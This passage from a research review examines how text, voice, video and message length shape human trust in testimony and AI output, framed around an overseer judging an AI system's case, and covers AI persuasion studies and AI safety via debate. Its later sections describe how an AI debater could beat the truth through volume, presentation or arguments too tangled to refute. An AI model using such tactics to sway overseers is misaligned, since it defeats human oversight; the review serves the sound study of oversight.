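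The objection about questioning is stronger. Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching someone tell it. They usually report learning of it from physical evidence or a third party, often days or months later. Trained interviewers who hold back evidence and then ask about it, or analysts who score a statement for valid verbal cues, can reach around 70% accuracy. But these methods rely on what the speaker says, so they need a conversation or a careful reading more than they need the speaker in the room. The child-witness trials support this, because they included questioning and still showed no advantage in seeing the child live.

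This suggests that an overseer would learn more from asking the engineer a follow-up question and checking the answer against the logs than from seeing the engineer's face, though the experiments haven't compared the two directly.

### Whether presence keeps people honest

Presence could still be useful if it stopped people from lying. Van Zant and Kray (2014), in *I can't lie to your face*, gave 297 people a choice between sending another player a true message and a false one that could earn them an extra $2. When the experimenter delivered the message, 69% chose the true one, compared with 83% when they had to read it aloud to the other player in person. The other player was a research assistant who stood silently, so fear of awkward questions can't explain the difference.

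Even a modest deterrent can matter more than any improvement in lie detection. A judge who believed everyone would be right 69% of the time in one case and 83% in the other. A judge with the average hit rates from Bond and DePaulo's review would be right about 57% and 59% of the time, which is worse than the trusting judge in both cases.

Other results give the idea less support. In the 2015 bargaining game, people lied about as often face to face as over text chat, though they seemed to prefer leaving things out in person and telling outright lies in text. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), a repeat of a 2004 study of everyday lying found that people told most of their lies over the phone and video chat. Studies of everyday lying record which medium people happened to use, so they don't show that the medium made them lie.

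In Nieken and Walther's *Honesty in Virtual Communication* (2024), male participants chose whether to send a text or a video message, and they chose text more often when they were lying. Recipients were about equally willing to act on text and video, so they missed the little information that the choice contained. Nobody was assigned a medium, so the experiment can't show whether requiring video would have made the liars honest. Any such effect would depend on the speaker's conscience or embarrassment, so it gives no reason to expect an AI system to become more truthful because it has to use a voice or a face.

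### A written story and an AI verdict on a slider

In an experiment from December 2025, the same judges saw human testimony as written accounts and AI output as marks on a slider. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had people read ten short accounts of events such as operations, car accidents and missed deadlines. Half of the accounts contained lies. Beside each account was the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The reader then gave a verdict on an identical slider. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set it to be right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. Of the 493 people recruited, 373 passed the checks.

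When the AI classified an account as a lie, readers moved its verdict an average of 19 points towards the truthful end, compared with only 5 points the other way when it classified an account as true. The more confident the AI's accusation was, the further readers moved from it, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations.

There is a simpler explanation. Suppose that readers form their own view of an account and settle somewhere between that and the AI's verdict:

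final verdict = w × AI verdict + (1 − w) × own view

If readers give the AI half the weight (w = 0.5) and start from a mildly trusting +14, they will correct an average accusation of −25 upward by 19.5 points and an average endorsement of +25 downward by 5.5. Those corrections almost exactly match the published averages. The same readers would correct a hesitant accusation of −5 upward by 9.5 points, to +4.5, and a confident one of −45 upward by 29.5, to −15.5. The confident accusation would still have persuaded them more, so a larger correction to a more extreme verdict doesn't by itself show that confidence put people off.

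Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The good AI scored 0.90 alone, and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the poor AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, which wasn't a significant difference. People clearly used the good AI's advice, but they would have scored higher by copying it. Those who thought they were better at the task than the AI tended to depart from its verdicts more.

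The person in this experiment had around 150 words to tell a story, while the AI's judgment appeared as one mark on a line. The story may have influenced participants more partly because it alone had any content. But every participant saw both in these formats, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from ordinary trust in people or reluctance to accuse someone of lying. Participants also had no money at stake. To test the effect of format, researchers would have to show some participants the AI's reasons, written out at the same length as the story. That would also be closer to a typical code review, where the AI system writes several paragraphs and the engineer may write only a line.

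## The same content by text, voice or video, including from AI

Unlike the slider experiment, which compared a full story with a bare mark, other studies have given everyone the same words and changed only the medium. The words were political messages or answers that supposedly came from AI systems.

### Political messages on video and in writing

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 short clips on 7,609 Americans. Two-thirds of the clips were political ads and the rest were popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each clip, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch it, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing.

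People who watched a clip were more likely than readers to believe that the events in it really happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the ads and 0.28 for the COVID-19 videos. Watching increased agreement with the message's main claim much less, by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations respectively. With effects of that size, if half of readers agreed with a claim, about 53% or 54% of viewers would.

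"Belief" here means believing that the speaker really said the words. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, the question was whether he had said it, which a video shows better than a transcript does. (Synthetic voices may weaken that evidence. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that fabricated speeches were harder to spot when the voice came from software than when it came from an actor.) The overseer at the payments company wants to know whether the engineer's objection is right, not whether he made it, so the smaller effect on attitudes is the better guide to her case.

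That effect is small, but so was the effect of the messages. Reading an ad's transcript moved attitudes by only 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, so putting the ad on video roughly doubled its effect. People have often already made up their minds about the minimum wage or climate change, so an overseer with no prior opinion about a code change might be persuaded more by either text or video.

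### Errors that people miss when they listen

Wittenberg and colleagues didn't test whether video made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the way AI output is presented has this effect. Across two experiments, 1,222 people received short answers on topics such as appendicitis and the Titanic. Some read them on a page that looked like an online encyclopedia, some watched a screen recording of a chatbot typing them out, and some heard a voice assistant speak them.

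The wording was the same in all three. Half the answers were accurate, and the researchers had planted errors in the rest. Some errors took no outside knowledge to spot, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

People found the spoken answers more credible than the encyclopedia page, mainly because they were less suspicious of the inaccurate ones. In both experiments, listeners distinguished accurate from inaccurate answers less well than readers of the page did. In the first experiment, people using the chatbot distinguished them better than listeners did, and not significantly worse than readers of the page. In the second, they did worse than readers of the page and about as badly as listeners. Real brand names made no difference.

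Anderl and colleagues suggest two explanations. A reader can go back over a sentence that seemed odd, while a listener usually hears it once. Conversation may also bring out habits people learned from talking to one another, including the assumption that the other party is trying to tell the truth. The encyclopedia page can be reread and isn't conversational, while the voice is conversational and is usually heard only once. The chatbot is conversational but can be reread, which would explain why it tended to fall in between.

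Participants' own reports only partly fit this account. The mental effort they reported didn't differ significantly between the three formats, though they might have reported less if listening had left them less able to examine the answers. They had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they heard the voice or watched the chatbot, but nobody varied that feeling independently, so it may not be what made the answers more credible.

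Anderl and colleagues found that listeners had more trouble following the answers than readers did, yet believed them more. In the microphone experiments, speakers who were harder to follow lost credibility. These results are compatible because Anderl and colleagues also found that people who followed the answers more easily (higher processing fluency) tended to believe them more. Voice may have some other advantage over text that outweighs the extra effort. If so, an engineer on a bad line would gain some credibility by speaking and lose some because of the echo, but no experiment has measured the two effects together.

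People also seem to misjudge how the medium affects them. When asked in general terms which source they trusted, participants put online encyclopedias first. A company that asked its overseers which channel they trust could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which one misleads them.

### False health claims in a chat window

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a similar pattern using only screenshots. The 405 participants saw four health claims in Polish, two true and two false. Each person saw all four as online articles, as ChatGPT conversations or as forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

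| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

False claims scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher when they appeared as a ChatGPT conversation instead of an article, but the format made no significant difference to true claims. With a shift of that size, an overseer who accepts 20% of false claims in article form would accept about 35% in conversation form.

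Participants were worst at telling true claims from false ones in the forum format. Those posts were presented as written by people, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on trust in AI. The formats also differed in more than conversational style, since the forum posts carried a username that suggested medical expertise and the articles had a photograph and sharing buttons. The study tested only two false claims, which limits how far its results generalize, especially because one of them promotes urine therapy.

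If the pattern holds more widely, a shared channel won't always protect the judge, because this shift mostly helps the side that is wrong and so doesn't cancel. In the table, a true claim leads a false one by 1.00 when both are articles and by 0.53 when both are ChatGPT conversations. If the true claim is an article and only the false one is a conversation, the lead is 0.61. Moving the true claim into the chat window as well would make the channels equal without making the truth any easier to see. (Participants rated claims one at a time and never saw two that contradicted each other, so a direct comparison might turn out differently.)

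### Adding a voice to the text

A voice has an effect even when the text stays on the screen, so being unable to reread can't be the whole reason voices are convincing. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans put 20 set questions about subjects such as medication, travel and cooking to a mock AI system. Those who heard a synthetic voice speak the replies as well as reading them rated the replies as more accurate than those who only read them did.

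The voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought it would be if the information were wrong, or whether they said they would check it elsewhere. That is mildly reassuring for oversight, since an overseer who is convinced by a wrong answer will do less damage if they still check it. But people may not check even when they say they would. The experiment also didn't compare ratings of right and wrong replies, so it shows that the voice shifted ratings but not whether it affected people's ability to tell right replies from wrong ones.

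Synthetic voices have improved since these experiments, and people can now hold spoken conversations with AI systems. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". In both text and speech, these conversations changed people's opinions more than conversations about an unrelated topic did. Only 24 people took part by voice, and they could see a transcript as they talked. Moore and colleagues did not compare voice directly with text, so the experiment shows that a current model can persuade by voice but not whether it does so better than in text.

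OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, from 2024, rated the model's persuasion risk as low by voice and marginally medium in writing. These ratings don't establish that text is more persuasive than voice, because the text tests measured opinions on political topics while the voice tests measured hypothetical party preferences.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a much larger trial, on emotional well-being, that did assign the medium at random. Researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them accounts with text only or with one of two voice personalities, and asked them to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Of these, 981 completed the trial. Repeating it with planted errors would show whether people get better at catching mistakes in speech as the novelty wears off, which a single online session can't show.

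### More reasons on the screen

A written channel can also carry more or less of an AI system's working. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The simplest display gave only its overall verdict. The fullest added one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications, with written reasons for each verdict. (Mishra and colleagues call the photographs and specifications "modalities", but these are what the AI looked at. The advice itself always reached people on a screen.)

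People made the right decision 61.8% of the time with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest. A right decision means either following good advice or overriding bad advice, so:

share right = 0.75 × good advice followed + 0.25 × bad advice overridden

| Display | Good advice followed | Bad advice overridden | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
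| Separate verdicts and reasons | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

With the fuller display, people followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell when the AI was right (d′) rose only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38, while their bias (c) went from −0.31 to −0.56, a clear shift towards believing the AI. Their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right, and it would have improved more if they had copied the AI every time. If people reacted in the same way to a worse AI, the fuller display would lower their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 47% of the time. An overseer could face an AI that is wrong this often if she is given only hard cases to review.

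The five-point rise combines the effects of two changes. Separate verdicts added about 2.2 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and written reasons added slightly more.

Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI more when the two agreed, but didn't change their decisions when the two conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed, although in everyday life agreement between two checks is usually a good sign. An overseer may be similarly reassured when an AI system's tests and code scan both find no problems, even if both checks miss the same kinds of flaws.

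### What people say when they talk instead of type

Most experiments that compare media fix the words in advance, so they leave out how the medium changes the message. A voice assistant reading encyclopedia prose aloud is a little artificial for the same reason, since people would probably write differently for listeners.

*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and an AI system that always took the opposing side. The students argued about cases from their course, such as what Netflix should prioritise, and chose each time whether to talk or type. They used about 263 more words per debate when they talked. The average across both formats was 375 words, so spoken arguments were roughly twice as long as typed ones. Spoken arguments were also more repetitive and covered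 a wider range of ideas.

Two students who wanted Netflix to license more shows illustrate the difference. The student who typed made three specific arguments in the first message and spent the rest of the debate refining them and returning to the same example. The student who spoke used nearly twice as many words, many of them in phrases like "you know", and moved on to discuss using AI to create content, cutting production costs and trying out new features on customers.

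Much of the wider range of ideas in the spoken debates comes from their greater length. On Jain and Wang's measure of range, speech scored 1.4 points higher than typing, but only about 0.18 points higher after they adjusted for word count. The students also weren't randomly assigned to a medium. Nearly all of them used both, and Jain and Wang compared each student's spoken debates with their typed ones, so talkative students choosing to speak can't fully explain the result. But students may have chosen to speak on days when they had more to say, which could explain part of it.

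A wider range of arguments isn't necessarily better, and the study didn't measure their quality. An engineer on a call might mention an objection that he would have cut from a memo but that turns out to matter most, or he might bury his best point among four weaker ones. His case would therefore differ between call and memo even if the overseer were indifferent to the medium. A transcript of the call would put his case on the same screen as the AI system's answer and remove his tone of voice, but it would still read like someone talking.

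### Why some experiments found no effect

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, seem to contradict much of this. They showed 606 people four short texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text, and found no difference in how competent or trustworthy the texts seemed. Anderl and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's conversational nature was less obvious in this experiment, which used still images. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found an effect.

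A better explanation is that Huschens and colleagues used only texts without major errors. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also found no effect of format on true claims, so the results are consistent where the two experiments overlap. The ratings in Huschens and colleagues' experiment were also above 4 out of 5 in every format, which left little room for a ChatGPT window to raise them. A company that tested its review screen only on correct AI output could likewise wrongly conclude that the format is harmless.

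In another experiment, Tessitore and colleagues had people work through story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or speech. The speech group reported more general trust in technology, by 0.59 standard deviations, but did not rate the answers as more truthful or doubt the system's accuracy less. An effect that large would be unmistakable in an experiment the size of Anderl's. Here its p-value was 0.019, so the sample was probably small and could easily have missed a modest effect on truthfulness. The questionnaire also had nine items. If they were independent and speech had no effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in six.

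The studies may disagree partly because they asked people about different things. *Believing Anthropomorphism* found that a voice changed how accurate the replies seemed but not how trustworthy the system seemed, while Tessitore and colleagues found higher general trust and no change in perceived truthfulness. In *Channel Effects on Online Health Information Seeking in the Age of AI*, 300 people got health information as text, as short videos or from an AI. They rated the AI as a more credible source than the videos, but the channel's effect on the credibility of the information itself was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). An overseer's general opinion of an AI system may therefore be a poor predictor of whether she will believe a particular wrong answer from it.

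The best-supported finding seems to be that people catch fewer errors when they hear an answer than when they read it on a plain page, though this rests on one team's two experiments with general-knowledge questions. The evidence that a chat window has a similar effect is weaker, because the effect was not significant in the first of those experiments and the health study tested only four claims. The main obstacle to applying either finding to oversight is that participants only watched or listened.

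Anderl and colleagues expect conversation to have a stronger effect in real use, because people would feel more as if they were dealing with someone. But a person in a real conversation can also ask questions, such as why a loud noise would stop a wolf from noticing her. An overseer who asks questions like that might catch more errors than she would by reading a static page, or she might get a fluent explanation and believe that too.

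## AI against human persuaders: the effect of speed and length

Even if the engineer and the AI system typed to the overseer in the same chat window, their channels would be unequal, because the AI system writes much more and much faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an AI system's persuasiveness comes from this difference in speed and length. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

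### The contest

In the first three experiments, people rated their support for a policy position in British politics from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, a persuader's effect is:

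effect = average attitude after persuasion − average attitude after neutral chat

The human persuaders included randomly chosen lay people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to rely on information.

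Across the pooled experiments, AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Coaching may have helped by more than the 0.5-point difference between these margins, because the uncoached debaters had lost by 6.0 points in the first experiment.

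| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Free AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI with a cap on length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Free AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, an AI message takes over a minute to read, while a debater's message takes about 14 seconds. People therefore probably spent most of their time with the AI reading its messages and much of their time with a debater waiting for replies.

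The rules slowed the human persuaders. Nobody could paste text, which kept out AI-written messages, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. An engineer who pasted in a memo they wrote the day before would avoid much of this disadvantage.

### Slowing the AI down

The cap in the third row of the table was part of the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues took their targets, 51 words and 92 seconds per message, from the debaters in the first experiment. They imposed the delay by drawing a waiting time at random for each message. Length was harder to control, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Each day, the researchers therefore worked out what length to request so that the overall average would end up on target:

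ℓ_t = (Ē − p_t M̄_t) / (1 − p_t)

ℓ_t is the length they requested on day t, Ē is the debaters' average, M̄_t is the model's average so far, and p_t is the share of the planned conversations already collected. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words over the first half, they would request 41 for the second half. The cap matched the debaters' average length, but single messages could be longer or shorter.

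The capped AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the free AI, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The draw alone doesn't prove that the AI's lead came from throughput, because a heavy enough handicap would reduce any strong persuader to a draw. But the result is more convincing because the researchers chose the cap to match the debaters' length and speed, not to produce a draw. The interval is still consistent with a lead of about 1.6 points, or two-fifths of the original.

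The capped AI also still wrote more than the coached debaters. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, against 4.7 for theirs. Multiplying turns by message length gives about 350 words from the AI and 280 from the debater, or about a quarter more from the AI. Since the two were about equally persuasive overall, the AI doesn't seem to have been more persuasive per word.

Writing speed probably doesn't explain all of the AI's lead, though. Coaching seems to have cut that lead by about a third, even though coached debaters wrote slightly fewer words a minute than uncoached ones. Unless that improvement was due to chance or to differences between the two experiments, the debaters got better at something other than producing more text.

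### What the extra words contain

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume matters because more text contains more factual claims. They used an automated system to pick out each persuader's checkable claims and look them up on the web. The free AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the capped AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

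If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the cap's effect implies a gain of about 2.6 points each time the number doubles:

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6

People's ratings of their partners fit this account. The cap lowered ratings of argument strength and amount learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only six or seven.

The researchers call this explanation "claim density", but they counted claims per conversation, not per word. Assuming the uncapped AI took six turns, it made roughly one claim every 48 words, while the capped AI made one every 29. The capped AI was less persuasive despite making claims more densely, so persuasiveness seems to depend on the total number of claims, not their density.

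The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence for the cap, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The data also don't show why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader cares about. Readers might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An overseer persuaded for either of the first two reasons would at least be responding to what the AI system told her, but if she took length as a sign of strength, padding would persuade her just as well.

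Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action, so in their fourth experiment, on charitable giving, they told the AI to concentrate on what a donation would achieve. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

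So AI can change what people do with small sums of money, as well as what they say. But this experiment didn't include a capped AI, so it doesn't test the effect of throughput. It also probably kept the canvassers from having the spoken conversations they were used to.

### Length or delay

The cap made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Other studies have varied one at a time.

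Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied only the length and the expressed confidence of AI explanations, and asked 179 people how likely each answer was to be right. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The models were much weaker than today's.

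A delay alone can make an AI's answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant that started to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the thoughtfulness of its answers 5.76 after the shortest delay and about 6.1 after the longer ones. Many assumed the assistant was thinking during the wait. The length of the delay didn't change how much people trusted its information.

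Together, these two studies suggest that the free AI's lead came more from the length of its messages than from their speed. However, a 92-second wait is far longer than a 20-second one, and some people in the experiment by Tan and colleagues already took the longer delays as a sign of a fault. Settling the question would require testing one version of the AI that writes long messages slowly and another that writes short ones immediately.

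There is also some evidence against an effect of length. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers didn't predict how much people's confidence changed. But the study didn't randomly assign length, which varied along with other features of the answers, so this result doesn't outweigh an experiment that changed length on purpose.

### More persuasive and less accurate

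An AI system that makes three times as many claims gives an overseer more to check. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. About 81% were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

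Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight instructions, and 27% more effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. But with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In another test, a reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

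With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose but its persuasiveness didn't. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts gets more of them wrong.

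The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers these results good news for human reason, because evidence worked better than psychological tricks. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. But in the 2026 experiments, people mostly didn't notice when their partner was unreliable. Their sense that the partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. An overseer who can't check the claims herself may do no better than these participants.

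### When there is a right answer

People's attitudes to public policy can't be marked right or wrong, so the debater experiments don't show whether AI's throughput leads to worse decisions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for choosing correctly. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

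| | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |
| Claude | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and lowered it more when arguing for the wrong one. If we count believing the persuader as the response, these averages give a d′ of about 1.06 for Claude and 1.09 for the humans, and a c of −0.40 and −0.23 respectively. People distinguished good advice from bad about equally well with either persuader, but were more willing to believe Claude.

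Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, but it is unclear whether this explains Claude's lead. In an analysis that also controlled for tone and how confident the language was, the extra words accounted for 4.8 points of the roughly 8-point lead, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The clearest contributor was Claude's greater use of extreme words such as "completely", which explained about 1.4 points. That explanation doesn't apply to the debater experiments, where AI used fewer such words than the humans.

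A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gives a reason not to attribute AI's persuasiveness to length alone. DeepSeek v3 wrote more than three times as much as the human persuaders in the first study, but its overall lead over them wasn't statistically significant.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. At the start, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice, and the gap narrowed by about one point with each further question. The decline was mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They showed no such change towards human persuaders. An overseer who catches an AI system making a few mistakes may therefore become harder to persuade. However, the quiz tested general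 knowledge, where mistakes are easier to spot than in unfamiliar code.

### Persuasion without an opponent

In all of these experiments, each listener heard one persuader and nobody argued the other side, so the design resembles consultancy or ordinary human review more than debate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which used AI models as judges of legal disputes, suggests that a judge can move towards a one-sided case without being able to assess it, but needs some ability to compare cases to choose the stronger of two.

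An opponent could reduce the effect of throughput by pointing out that most of a long list is irrelevant. But a slow opponent could also make the inequality worse. At 34 words a minute, a debater who spent 30 words answering each of the free AI's 37 claims would need more than half an hour, and any claim he skipped might look conceded. No experiment here had a human and an AI system argue against each other in front of the same person, so which effect is larger is unknown.

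Everyday chatbot use has shown much smaller effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot had instructions to argue covertly against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. It moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert effect was small because the subject rarely came up. But an overseer who has to decide on a release must read the AI system's case, so she will have the persuasive conversation every time.

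It doesn't help her much that the effects fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but by then the code would have been running for months.

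## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

In a debate, an opponent wins by pointing out what is misleading, which nobody does for a listener who hears only one persuader. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where this is true.

### Why an opponent should help the truth

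In one of their examples, two AI systems argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare every destination, and a debater who has lied should end up defending a claim she can see is false.

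Under these rules a debater needs to find only one flaw in the other side's case, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. The rule should help a slow speaker who faces a long list of claims, provided the judge applies it. Irving and colleagues worried that the judge might instead keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that a weaker point was misleading.

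They also gave a mathematical version, in which the judge is a function H that reliably checks where the argument ends up. In a debate of two steps about a question q, the answer is yes if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that the first debater has some argument x that wins against every possible reply y. With enough steps and perfect play, such a judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes). That class is probably far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone.

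The result assumes that H responds to content. A human judge may also respond to wording, length or tone, and then an argument can win because no reply undoes the impression it made. A system trained to win will look for arguments like that. A simple way to write the problem down is

chance that the truth wins = σ(m + s)

where σ is the same function as in preference training, m is the truth's lead from being easier to defend, and s is its lead from presentation, which is negative when the liar presents better. Honesty is the winning strategy only while m is larger than the liar's advantage in presentation. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, also raises the possibility that a compelling lie could beat the correct answer.

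A dishonest debater may not need good presentation to mislead the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes arguments so tangled that the opponent can only guess which step is false, and so can't show the judge where to look. In the formula, m would then be close to zero.

### Experiments before 2026

The first experiments used people as debaters and gave judges written arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers answered questions about long stories that they had only 90 seconds to look at. Some workers also saw a short argument for each of two answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added written counter-arguments.

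Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited mostly university debaters for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges saw only the arguments and the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, but they could question both sides and decide when to stop. GPT-4 did the debating in some sessions.

Three later teams used AI debaters, which also argued in text. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, Akbir Khan's team (2024) hid the source text from human and AI judges, Zachary Kenton's team (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, and Salman Rahman's team (2025) had judges with mainstream or sceptical views assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

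| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | People | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | No (72% right with arguments, 75% without) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Yes (84% right, 74% with consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | No better than consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People and AI | Yes |
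| Kenton and colleagues | AI | AI | Not consistently, unless the judge lacked the source text |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | People and AI | Yes, but people gained less than in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues |

Debate helped most when the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't, so part of its benefit may come from showing the judge the relevant passage rather than from exposing lies. The overseer at the payments company, by contrast, can open the code but can't follow it. In the experiment closest to her case, Rein (2024) had AI systems debate about code before judges who had never programmed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes Rein's findings as mostly negative. However, the AI debaters in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate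 to make a difference.

### Detective stories in four styles

Unlike those experiments, the one by Liu and colleagues tested whether presentation could outweigh the merits of a case. They found that altering one side of a detective debate moved verdicts towards that side. For each of four stories, they had AI systems accuse two different suspects. Each of the 369 judges read one six-turn debate without seeing the story, and earned an extra $0.50 for picking the real culprit.

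For each story there was one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in all:

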